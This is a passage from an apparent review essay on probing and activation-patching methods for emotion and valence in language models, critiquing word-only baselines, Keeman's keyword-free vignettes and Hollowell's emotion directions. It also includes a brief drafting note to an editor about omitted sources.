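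*Structured but Silent* includes a similar test, which uses misleading requests. One is a question about how many cables are in a report titled "Current Stock", and the question itself gives the number. The model doesn't need to look anything up, although the title suggests that it does. On these requests the probe's accuracy fell by 34 points and the word-only classifier's by 45. The probe evidently picks up something that the classifier misses, but misleading wording makes it less accurate too.

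The way researchers assign labels can also lead a probe to detect words. In this study, they labeled whether a request changes something in the world strictly by its verbs, so "find a hotel" counted as a search even if the user meant to book one. The probe was 97% accurate on misleading requests aimed at this property, the one defined by wording, compared with 73% and 67% for the other two properties.

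Even when a probe beats a word-only classifier on average, the words alone may be enough to identify some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the kinds of step in a model's written reasoning, and in all three models the probes beat the best word-only classifier overall. But the word-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases. A valence probe could have the same weakness if, say, good news came in varied wording but bad news nearly always contained "unfortunately".

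The choice of baseline also matters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe requests with classifiers based on single words, word pairs, short character sequences, and text length. Character sequences were the strongest baseline, so a researcher who had tried only whole words would have overestimated the probes' advantage. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that its best score beats the strongest baseline. This rule is sensible, but when probes are trained at 30 layers, the best score may be high partly by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the layer using separate texts, as *Structured but Silent* did.

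Some researchers use a bag-of-words classifier to filter the training texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted probes that recognise conversations in which a model's reply could cause serious harm. The examples they had GPT-4o write relied too heavily on particular words. They changed how they generated the texts and used a bag-of-words classifier to remove those in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. This makes the probe less likely to rely on such words, but it can only remove cues that the classifier finds.

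### Words as the model stores them

A bag-of-words classifier learns about words only from its training texts. If "rebuffed" never occurs there, the classifier has no information about it. The word occurs many times in a language model's pretraining data, and the model's vector for it may lie close to the vector for "rejected". A probe could therefore beat a bag-of-words classifier simply because the model has information about more words.

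One test for word detection is to build the probe or direction from the embedding table, where no layer has yet combined the words. Hollowell averaged the table's vectors over the tokens of each story and computed emotion directions from these averages. Averaging ignores word order, so this method is a bag of words that uses the model's vectors instead of word counts.

Hollowell then found the main axis along which the 171 emotions differ and compared their positions on it with human valence ratings, which were available for 45 of them. Across the six Gemma 2 models, the correlation was 0.48–0.51 for vectors from the embedding table, which comes before the first layer, and 0.71–0.78 for vectors from two-thirds of the way through the network. Positions on the axis therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings with the embedding vectors and 51–60% with the deeper ones.

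The embedding-table figures depend on the cleaning step described above. Without it, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.07 in the four smaller models and 0.38 in the two largest. A researcher who skipped this step could have concluded that the smaller models' tables contain almost no information about valence, and that the layers must have computed nearly all of it.

Bollepally and colleagues found a similar pattern with trained probes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes' accuracy at identifying the emotion rose from the embedding level through the early layers and peaked at layer 11 of 28.

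A word-only baseline also changes the interpretation of another of Hollowell's results. Hollowell fitted a mapping between the emotion vectors of two models and used it to predict where an emotion left out of the fitting would lie in the second model. The vector closest to the prediction was nearly always the right one. But when Hollowell built the two sets of vectors from stories on different topics, a bag-of-words method did about as well, matching 88% of the emotions without any fitted mapping, even with single-word emotion names removed. The mapping may therefore work largely because stories about the same emotion use similar words, rather than because the models share an understanding of emotions.

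The higher valence correlation deeper in the network is harder to explain. The layers may combine words into an account of what happened to a character, or they may only represent the valence of individual words more clearly. Hollowell did not test whether the deeper valence axis is the same direction as the one in the embedding table.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Attention mixes information from different tokens even in an untrained network, and a probe can sometimes extract a good deal from the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore compares a trained model with 100 copies that keep its embedding table but have random weights in their layers. One task uses BERT, an early transformer model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The paper argues for reporting the trained model's lead over the random copies rather than its lead over guessing.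 In a separate task probing for spatial information, the trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations ahead of the copies.

A probe on a network with random weights can be nearly as accurate as one on a trained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified the part of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on the identity of the word.

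Some studies strengthen the untrained baseline. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) leaves the layers random but trains the word vectors on the task itself. That baseline can learn which words go with which label, so beating it is more impressive.

If a valence probe clearly beats such a baseline, training the layers must have helped. But the training may only have made the valence of single words easier to read, so this comparison can't show that the model infers what happened.

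### Do the deeper layers leave the words behind?

In the paraphrase test described earlier, Rizwan and colleagues found no layer deep enough to avoid the problem. On the harder of their two sets of sentences, shared wording still often outweighed shared meaning in the later layers.

They also trained probes to identify the token at each position from its vector. This was easy in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier after that, before getting harder again near the end. The middle layers also had the highest failure rates on the paraphrase test, so the vectors were not better at representing meaning where the tokens were hardest to identify. Wording may therefore still influence a layer even when the exact word is hard to recover from it.

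Rizwan and colleagues also tested models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning. These models were nearly perfect when the similarly worded sentence named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed only a property or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The paraphrase test didn't measure valence, so this is indirect evidence about it, but outcomes often depend on relations. "The landlord sued me and lost" and "I sued the landlord and lost" have nearly the same words but opposite outcomes for the speaker.

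### What a lead over the baseline contains

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can underestimate what a model adds. Suppose the word matches the outcome in 90 of 100 texts, and a model's vectors are blank for those 90 and encode the outcome only in the other 10. A probe on these vectors gets the 10 right and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of about 55%. A word-only baseline gets 90%. The probe scores about 35 points lower, even though the vectors encode the outcome in the 10 texts that the baseline gets wrong.

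Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both sources at once. If B is the baseline's information, φ is the model's vector and Perf is the probe's performance, the two measures are

simple difference = Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

conditional difference = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean the probe receives both items side by side, and the 0 replaces the missing vector. In the example, the combined probe gets all 100 texts right, so the conditional difference is +10 points.

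Hewitt and colleagues applied this to several properties, using single-word vectors as the baseline. For the sentiment of film-review sentences, ELMo's two later layers added 0.17 and 0.13 bits to what those vectors provided. A balanced yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. The simple difference gave almost the same figures. For parts of speech, the conditional measure showed that information beyond the single word remains in deeper layers than the simple difference had suggested.

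So there is some evidence that models add sentiment information that a linear probe can't get from separate words. Hewitt and colleagues measure *usable* information, meaning how well a particular kind of probe can predict the property. A computation can increase this without adding any facts, just as decrypting a document makes it readable without adding to its contents. For example, a layer that moves all the negative words to one side would help a linear probe even if it never combined two words. An increase in usable information could therefore come from contextual integration, a better arrangement of the vocabulary, or both.

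A conditional difference of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a model's vectors encode only whether something has reversed the usual meaning of the outcome word. Combined with the word, this determines the outcome, but a linear probe can't use it, because a reversal means bad news after "accepted" and good news after "rejected". A linear probe adds up its evidence and can't make the effect of one item depend on another. The conditional difference would be zero even though the model had computed most of what is needed to determine the outcome.

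Raimondi and Gabbrielli also examined the classifiers' mistakes. Their probes mostly confused neighbouring levels of difficulty, while the word-only classifier's errors were more scattered. They take this as evidence that the model's vectors reflect the order of the levels. But the probes also confused two levels that are not neighbours: questions that ask students to apply something and questions that ask them to create something. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both kinds of question tend to be phrased as commands. Part of the probes' advantage over the word-only classifier may therefore come from detecting phrasing, which a bag of words largely misses, rather than difficulty.

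For outcomes, the most informative texts are those that the probe gets right and the word-only classifier gets wrong. If these texts contain rare words such as "rebuffed", the probe has benefited from the model's larger vocabulary. If they are texts such as "The complaint against me was rejected", where a familiar word suggests the wrong outcome, they are much better evidence that the model represents what happened.

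## Texts that convey the outcome without the word

A researcher can write texts that leave the word out, rather than look for texts in which a familiar word suggests the wrong sentiment or outcome. Keeman opens with a woman at a kitchen table laid for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee has gone cold, and a man's photo and a small urn sit opposite her. Most readers will gather that he has died and she is grieving, although the scene contains no word for grief.

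If a probe for grief relies on words like "grief" and "devastated", it should do no better than guessing when they are missing. If it still works, it must be using something else in the text, which could be the situation as a whole or another word, such as "urn".

A fall in the probe's score is ambiguous too. The probe might do worse because the text only hints at the emotion, which may leave it unclear to people as well. Researchers therefore need to know how people read the same texts. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) describes one way to find out. One group of people described events in which they had felt a given emotion. A second group read the descriptions without the emotion word and chose the emotion the writer had most likely felt.

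Removing the word is an old idea in this field. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018) describes an entry to a competition whose organisers deleted words such as "sad", "angry" and their synonyms from tweets. Systems had to predict which emotion the missing word expressed.

What counts as a keyword depends on what a study is probing for. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) uses crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people complete the sentence "I felt ___ when ___". In one example, someone felt "sad" when they "received dozens of job rejections". With "sad" deleted, the text would have no keyword for a study of emotions, but "rejections" would still be a keyword for a study of outcomes.

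### Two sets of texts

Keeman compared two sets of texts. The first has 80 keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT, ten for each of eight emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Crowd-enVENT has no category for anticipation, so it is unclear how Keeman chose the ten anticipation texts.

The second set has 96 vignettes, short scenes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote for the study. They cover the same eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. The grief vignettes, for example, are about bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Keeman's rules banned emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content.

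The experiment followed the method of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025). The model reads two worked examples and then a new text. Keeman takes the model's internal vector at the colon after "Answer", just before the model names an emotion. The worked examples contain emotion words, but they are the same for every text, so they can't help a probe tell one text from another. When Keeman removed the examples for one model, the probes did equally well.

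Tak and colleagues also used crowd-enVENT, and Keeman counts their work among the studies that relied on explicit emotion words. That may overstate the contrast, because the emotion word in crowd-enVENT has its own blank and the description of the event need not name the emotion.

### Detecting emotion and identifying it

Keeman tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set of probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts, and another identified which of the eight emotions a text conveyed.

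| Model | Emotional or neutral, vignettes | Layer where this levels off | Which emotion, keyword-rich texts | Which emotion, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
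| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Without any emotion words, the probes separated emotional from neutral text almost perfectly by AUROC, within the first 9–38% of the network. Identifying the emotion was harder, with AUROCs about 1–7% lower than on the keyword-rich texts and the largest drops in the smallest models.

Keeman concludes that the models have two separate mechanisms. The first, "affect reception", detects that something emotional is happening and doesn't need keywords. The second, "emotion categorization", identifies which emotion it is and partly depends on keywords.

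The scores do rule out the simplest version of the keyword explanation. A probe that responded only to words such as "devastated" could not score 0.93 or more on texts without them. (Keeman compares these scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy and not to AUROC, but they are far above chance on either measure.)

The case for two mechanisms is weaker. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than spotting that a text is emotional, so a single mechanism could also score perfectly on the easy task and lower on the hard one. The two sets of texts also differ in more than their keywords. Many members of the public wrote the first set, one psychologist wrote the second, and the vignettes average 116 words. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop.

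Topic may also have inflated the eight-way scores. Keeman describes dividing the texts into five parts with a similar mix of emotions, training on four and testing on the fifth. If the division ignored topic, nearly every vignette in the test part shared its emotion and topic with at least one vignette in the training parts. A probe could then identify a bereavement vignette as grief because it resembled other bereavement vignettes. Holding out a whole topic at a time would prevent this.

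Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion had similar vectors across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few vignettes, the tests had only about a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the question remains open.

### Moving a probe between the two sets

If the models represent grief the same way whether or not a text names it, a probe trained on one set of texts should work on the other. Keeman's probes did transfer, and in every model they transferred better from the vignettes to the keyword-rich texts than the reverse. In Llama 1B instruct, the scores were 0.924 and 0.809, respectively.

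Keeman's explanation is that probes trained on vignettes pick up a purer emotion signal, while probes trained on keyword-rich texts rely partly on keywords. But the keyword-rich texts are also easier to classify, so any probe would tend to score higher on them. A fairer comparison is how far each transferred probe scores below a probe trained on the set being tested. The table shows these gaps, calculated from Keeman's figures.

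| Model | Keyword-rich probe, tested on vignettes | Shortfall | Vignette probe, tested on keyword-rich texts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.809 | 0.124 | 0.924 | 0.075 |
| Llama 1B base | 0.852 | 0.102 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 0.925 | 0.056 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Llama 8B base | 0.927 | 0.061 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 0.921 | 0.066 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
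| Gemma 9B base | 0.943 | 0.046 | 0.958 | 0.042 |

In the two smallest models, the keyword-rich probes still fall short by 0.05–0.06 more than the vignette probes, which fits Keeman's explanation. In three of the four larger models, the difference is less than 0.01, so the difficulty of the texts could explain nearly all of the asymmetry in those models.

The fact that the probes transfer at all may be more informative than the asymmetry. Even the worst probe trained on keyword-rich texts scored 0.809 on texts without emotion words. But the two sets presumably share some other vocabulary, because people who describe sad events also mention funerals and hospitals.

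Keeman also found that the vectors clustered more strongly by kind of text than by emotion in four of the six models. In the other two, Llama 8B instruct and Gemma 9B base, they clustered more strongly by emotion. So a probe can find the emotion in these vectors even when the kind of text has a larger effect on them.

### Knocking out layers

To find out which layers emotion classification depends on, Keeman zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured how far accuracy fell.

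Attention layer 9 mattered most in Llama 1B instruct. Removing it cut accuracy by 52.5% on the keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on the vignettes. This agrees with Tak and colleagues, who found that copying the output of attention layers 9–11 in the same model could transfer an emotion between texts.

Keeman calls a layer critical if removing it lowers accuracy by more than 20%. Of the 16 attention layers in Llama 1B instruct, one was critical for the keyword-rich texts and 12 for the vignettes. In the base version, two were critical for the keyword-rich texts and seven for the vignettes. The difference almost disappeared in the larger models. Llama 8B instruct had no critical attention layers for the keyword-rich texts and one for the vignettes, and neither Gemma model had any for either set. Replacing a layer's output with noise instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

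Keeman takes this to mean that keywords provide a shortcut, and that without them a small model has to combine information across most of its layers. This is plausible, but the result could also arise because the small models are less confident in their answers on the vignettes. If a model scores "grief" only slightly higher than "loathing", almost any damage could change its answer, even damage to a layer that does nothing specific to emotion. Comparing only texts on which the model was equally confident would help separate these explanations.

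### Copying vectors between the two sets

Keeman next used activation patching, copying vectors from a source text into the model's run on a target text. At the best layers, the success rates were 75–87.5% when both texts came from the keyword-rich set and 44.6–62.5% when both were vignettes.

Copying vectors from keyword-rich texts into vignettes produced the most unusual results. When both texts conveyed the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 87.5% of cases at the best layer in the three models Keeman reports in detail. When the emotions differed (for example, rage copied into grief), it succeeded in 100%. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the right emotion from the vignette.

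Whether this follows depends on what counts as a success, which Keeman describes in two ways. In describing the method, Keeman counts a patch as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. By that measure, copying rage into grief succeeds when the model moves towards answering "rage", which would mean the patch had transferred a specific emotion, the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. In discussing the results, Keeman instead counts a patch as successful if the model correctly identifies the emotion of the target text, here "grief". Tak and colleagues used the first definition.

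Under the second definition, we would also need to know how often the model answered correctly without the patch. If it already labelled those vignettes as grief, a 100% success rate could mean the patch did nothing.

The samples were also small. The same-emotion rate of 87.5% is seven successes in eight pairs of texts, with a 95% confidence interval of 53–98%. All 17 different-emotion pairs succeeded. If the true rates were equal, the single failure among the 25 pairs would fall in the same-emotion group 32% of the time. These results are therefore not good evidence that the rates differ, although Keeman's interpretation relies on the difference.

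### The cue words that remain

The probing results are the strongest part of the study, but the main doubt about them is whether the vignettes lack lexical cues. Keeman screened them with lists of about 20–25 words each for anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise, and with lists of about 35 positive and 35 negative words. A text passed if it had no listed emotion words and at most one positive or negative word. Keeman reports that the overwhelming majority passed. Two of the eight emotions, trust and anticipation, had no list.

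Keeman infers from this that the models are not detecting keywords. The inference holds for the words on the lists, but not for "urn", which is not an emotion word but is strong evidence of a death. Another vignette involves a falsified report, and "falsified" suggests wrongdoing in almost any context. A bag-of-words classifier learns such words from its training texts, so nobody has to list them in advance.

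A classifier can also sort texts by vocabulary when no single word is as revealing as "urn". Suppose that 50 words each appear in 20% of emotional texts and 5% of neutral ones, independently of each other. A classifier that checks for just one of these words has an AUROC of 0.575. A classifier that counts how many of the 50 appear finds an average of 10 in an emotional text and 2.5 in a neutral one, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier would have trouble finding the right 50 words with only 192 texts. But they show how a set of texts could pass a check against a short word list and still be easy to sort by vocabulary.

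Keeman did not train such a classifier on the vignettes. This is the most important gap in the study, because the comparison would take little work and could go either way. The case for contextual integration would be much stronger if a word-only classifier scored close to 0.5, but if it scored 0.95, the probes' perfect scores would be weak evidence about what the models infer.

The probes' early perfect score doesn't settle the matter either. Keeman treats it as a sign of a robust early mechanism, but we would also expect an early peak from a tally of cue words, because a single attention layer can already gather information from many words at once.

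### Vivid texts without emotion

Keeman did address the possibility that a probe might separate the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts by style, since the vignettes are more vivid. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional narratives on subjects such as spectrometer calibration, watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. They averaged 105 words, close to the vignettes' average of 116.

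Keeman then ran the existing probe for Llama 1B instruct on the 24 texts without retraining it. At layer 10, the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. None exceeded 0.5, and the highest, 0.34, was for a description of a salt flat.

This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect vivid writing. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't rely on cue words, because Keeman kept human stakes, personal relationships, moral questions and danger out of these narratives, so they are unlikely to contain words about families, illness or betrayal. A word-only classifier could pass the same test because it found none of its cue words in a passage about canal locks.

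The narratives' scores averaged 0.32 at what Keeman calls layer 0, where some were above 0.5. The average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. Keeman describes the layer-0 probe as effectively a bag-of-words classifier and argues that the later layers resolve what word statistics cannot.

This is the closest the study comes to a word-only baseline, but it isn't a clean one because attention has already mixed in information from other words. Keeman read the vectors at the colon after "Answer", which is the same token in every text, so any variation in the scores must come from that information. The improvement with depth could reflect either an understanding of the scene or a better weighting of its words.

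### A larger set with closer matches

Keeman later expanded the collection to 480 texts. It has 192 keyword-free vignettes and 192 neutral texts, each matched to one of the vignettes in characters, setting, length and structure. The rest are vignettes of moderate intensity and more of the vivid but unemotional narratives. The closer matching is an improvement because a probe can no longer use characters or setting to separate the keyword-free vignettes from the neutral texts.

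The vocabulary checks are also more thorough. Emotion words, identified with a lexicon of about 14,000 words, are slightly less common in the vignettes than in the matched neutral texts (6.0% of words against 7.1%). But negative words from a second, broader list of positive and negative words are almost three times as common in the vignettes (3.1% against 1.1%). These words describe the situation rather than feelings, but a classifier could still use them.

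The third check used a classifier that processes words in context and was trained on other texts. On average, it gave the vignettes a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for their neutral partners. It identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of a set of keyword-rich texts. This fits Keeman's claim that detecting emotion is easier than identifying it. The unfamiliar style may also have impaired the classifier, since its accuracy was well below the 14.3% expected from guessing and it labelled vignettes of most emotions as disgust.

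None of these checks involved training a word-only classifier on the vignettes themselves, so the gap in the first study remains. The new set would suit such a test well, since a researcher could train the classifier on some matched pairs and test it on pairs from new topics. Both sets also share a weakness, since Keeman wrote all the texts and no independent group of people has confirmed which emotions they convey.

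### What the embedding table gets from keyword-free stories

There is some direct evidence that a text can reveal an emotion through its vocabulary without naming it. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell studied Gemma 2 27B with emotion stories of the kind described earlier, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote under instructions not to name the emotion. Hollowell read 300 of the stories, found none that used the word or an obvious variant, and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

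Here too, Hollowell computed emotion directions from the embedding table alone, and compared them with those from layer 31 of 46.

| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the directions for "afraid" and "scared" (1 = identical) | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of the directions for "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal (how intense or calm an emotion is) | 0.179 | 0.668 |

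The pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was also much the same in the embedding table and at layer 31, with a similarity of 0.882 between the two. Stories about being afraid and stories about being scared evidently use similar words even when they use neither "afraid" nor "scared". Banning the emotion word therefore leaves much emotional information in the other words.

The deeper layers do add something. As in the comparison described earlier, the directions match human ratings of valence better in those layers, and most of the correlation with arousal appears only there. The arousal result is less stable, though, because it depended on the layer and on how many emotions Hollowell included.

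Another of Hollowell's findings suggests that the directions don't just detect the emotion's name. Hollowell ran the model on 47,274 documents from other sources and looked for the token that matched each direction most strongly. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the strongest match was on that word only 6.1% of the time. The directions could still detect other cue words. At least 52% of them matched most strongly on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. The vectors at such tokens may summarise earlier text, but the match could also be an accident of how the model stores them.

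### Emotional is not the same as bad

The probes that scored perfectly on Keeman's vignettes separated emotional from neutral text. They put grief and ecstasy in the same category, so they could succeed without any information about valence. Even if a word-only classifier failed on these vignettes, the perfect scores would not show that the models represent good and bad outcomes. The eight-way probes had to separate positive emotions from negative ones, but Keeman doesn't report how often they confused the two.

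Each kind of text removes some explanations and leaves others.

| Texts | What they control | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that avoid the emotion's name | The name itself | All other vocabulary |
| Vignettes with neutral texts on the same topics | Listed emotion words and, for detecting emotion, broad topic | Cue words such as "urn", and vividness |
| Vivid but unemotional narratives | Vividness and length | The vocabulary of people, harm and loss |
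| Vignettes with closely matched neutral texts | Characters, setting, length and structure | The few words that differ within each pair |

To study outcomes with such texts, a researcher would need to replace the neutral partner with one in which things turned out well. For example, one vignette about a job interview might end with the applicant packing a suitcase for the new city, and the other might end with the applicant unpacking it. Neither ending names the outcome, and the two share most of their words. "Packing" and "unpacking" still differ, so the researcher would also need pairs in which unpacking indicates a good outcome, for example because an applicant who had expected to leave home to find work can now stay.

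---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out Anthropic's twelve scenarios and the number-only templates because the researcher noted that a tool had marked that paper "not to be used" and asked you to confirm its use. I found no confirmation. If you approve it, that part still needs to be written. I described AIPsy-Affect without naming it because its page is marked to say it must never be named.

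## What activation patching can and cannot separate

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. But a patch can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to what happened to the speaker.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on the clean text, save its internal vectors and record an output score.
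2. Run it on the corrupted text and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted text again, but replace the vector at a chosen layer and position with the one saved in step 1. Record the new score.

The researcher then repeats step 3 for other layers and positions.

The score usually comes from the logits, the numbers a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary to rank candidates for the next token. For the PhD pair, a suitable score is s = logit("congratulations") − logit("sorry"). The effect of a patch is then

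raw effect = s(patched) − s(corrupted)

normalised effect = [s(patched) − s(corrupted)] / [s(clean) − s(corrupted)]

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 0.5, the raw effect is 2.5 and the normalised effect is 0.5. A normalised effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. If the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the normalised effect is meaningless.

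The difference between the logits for "congratulations" and "sorry" can rise because the first rose or because the second fell. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that only damages the model can therefore look like a success. The corrupted run strongly favours "sorry", so anything that weakens the model's preferences raises the difference. They recommend checking each logit separately. The probability of the right answer can be used instead, but it can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so this measure could barely detect components that worked against the right answer.

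Researchers can also copy in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Suppose a model offers congratulations only if it finds both "accepted" and "me". The clean text is "They accepted me" and the corrupted text is "They rejected him". Copying only "accepted" into the corrupted text gives "They accepted him", and copying only "me" gives "They rejected me", so neither patch produces congratulations. Copying either "rejected" or "him" into the clean text removes the congratulations. Patching the corrupted run tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the reply, and patching the clean run tests whether it is necessary. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component can pass one test and fail the other.

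### Why position matters

Many patching studies plot the effect against the layer and look for a peak. Whether this plot is informative depends on the positions at which the researcher copied activations.

Let H(ℓ) be the full set of residual-stream vectors after layer ℓ, one for each token. The remaining layers compute the output from these vectors, so

output = F(H(ℓ))

where F stands for everything the later layers do. If a researcher copies the vectors at every position, the patched H(ℓ) is identical to the clean one, and F must return the clean output. The normalised effect is therefore exactly 1 at every layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for texts of equal length with aligned positions and the same padding. It holds whether the model infers outcomes or only spots words.

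With aligned texts, a layer profile can have a peak only if the researcher copied only some of the positions. This matters for the experiment on "accepted" and "rejected" because Venkatesh's description of the main procedure doesn't specify which positions were copied.

The model's design also determines much of the profile at individual positions. In these models, each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, and the model computes the next token from the vector at the last position. Suppose the clean text is "They accepted me today", the corrupted text is "They rejected me today", and each word is one token.

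Before the first layer, the two texts differ only at the outcome word, so copying the vector at that word gives an effect of 1 and copying the vector at "today" gives 0. After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at "today", so the two effects are reversed. "They" comes before the outcome word, so its vector is the same in both runs and copying it never has an effect.

The table shows the intermediate steps for an invented four-layer model. Its second layer moves 40% of the relevant difference from the outcome word to "today", and its third layer moves the rest.

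| Position copied | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "accepted" | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "me" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "today" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any pair of words that changes the reply, such as "Paris" and "Rome", would produce an effect that starts high at the changed word and ends high at the last token. Seeing this pattern with outcome words is therefore not evidence of anything specific to valence. The informative effects are those in between, which show where the information moves and whether other tokens carry it on the way.

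Tanyel and Ayvaz found this kind of movement in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. They gave the model short film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", followed by the start of a verdict to complete. The paired reviews had opposite sentiment and differed in two words, the adjective and the verb. At layer 2, copying the vector at either word shifted the verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer. By layer 10, copying the vector at the verb shifted it only 9% as far, because most of the sentiment information had moved towards the last word.

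The effects in the invented model add up to 1 at every layer, but effects in real models don't have to. In another model, Pythia-410m, copying the vectors at both words restored about 120% of the clean score at two of the later layers. Mixing vectors from two texts can evidently move the output further than either text does alone, so we shouldn't read a normalised effect as a share of the computation.

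Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a vector copied from a late layer reflects everything the earlier layers did in the clean run. A large effect at the last token, "today", at layer 20 therefore shows that the relevant information was there by that layer, but any earlier layer could have computed it. Researchers can isolate layer 20's own contribution by copying only what that layer adds to the residual stream.

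### The pair of texts sets the question

Patching traces only the difference between the clean and corrupted texts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation shows where the model processes the language.

Even a small change to the pair of prompts can alter the result. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early language model, usually completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads (units within an attention layer) that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found only one of the three by patching. When they changed the first two names instead, they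 found all three with nearly every version of patching they tried.

For outcomes, the main choice is between changing the outcome word and changing its context.

| | Word swap | Context swap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | "They accepted me today" | "The complaint against me was rejected today" |
| Corrupted text | "They rejected me today" | "The complaint from me was rejected today" |
| Effect at the outcome word before the first layer | 1 | 0 |
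| If the model responds only to the outcome word | The effect moves from the outcome word to the last token | The scores are the same, so there is nothing to locate |
| If the model infers the outcome | The effect moves from the outcome word to the last token | The effect moves from "against" to the last token, perhaps through "rejected" |

Patching with a word swap locates any difference between "accepted" and "rejected" that affects the reply. That difference could be the outcome, the words' general tone, or the replies that usually follow them in the training data. The explanations in the table's last two rows predict the same result for a word swap, so even a perfect patching result can't distinguish them.

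A context swap keeps "rejected" in both texts. The word's vector is the same in both runs before the first layer, so a later effect at that position must come from information that attention moved there from elsewhere in the sentence. The swapped words can also be cues. "Against" is a useful choice because it improves the speaker's outcome, but the model's score should fall if it treats "against" as a negative word.

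But bringing the context to the right place is not the same as combining it with the outcome word. A model might add up separate evidence from "against" and "rejected". Copying one position at a time can't rule this out. Let a and b stand for what the model holds at the two words at some layer, with a₀ and b₀ as their values in the corrupted run, and compare two possible rules for the score:

s = αa + βb

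s = αa + βb + γ(a − a₀)(b − b₀)

The second rule has an extra term that makes the effect of each word depend on the other. If we copy only one position, the other stays at its corrupted value, so the extra term is zero and both rules predict the same score. Their predictions differ only if we copy both positions at once.

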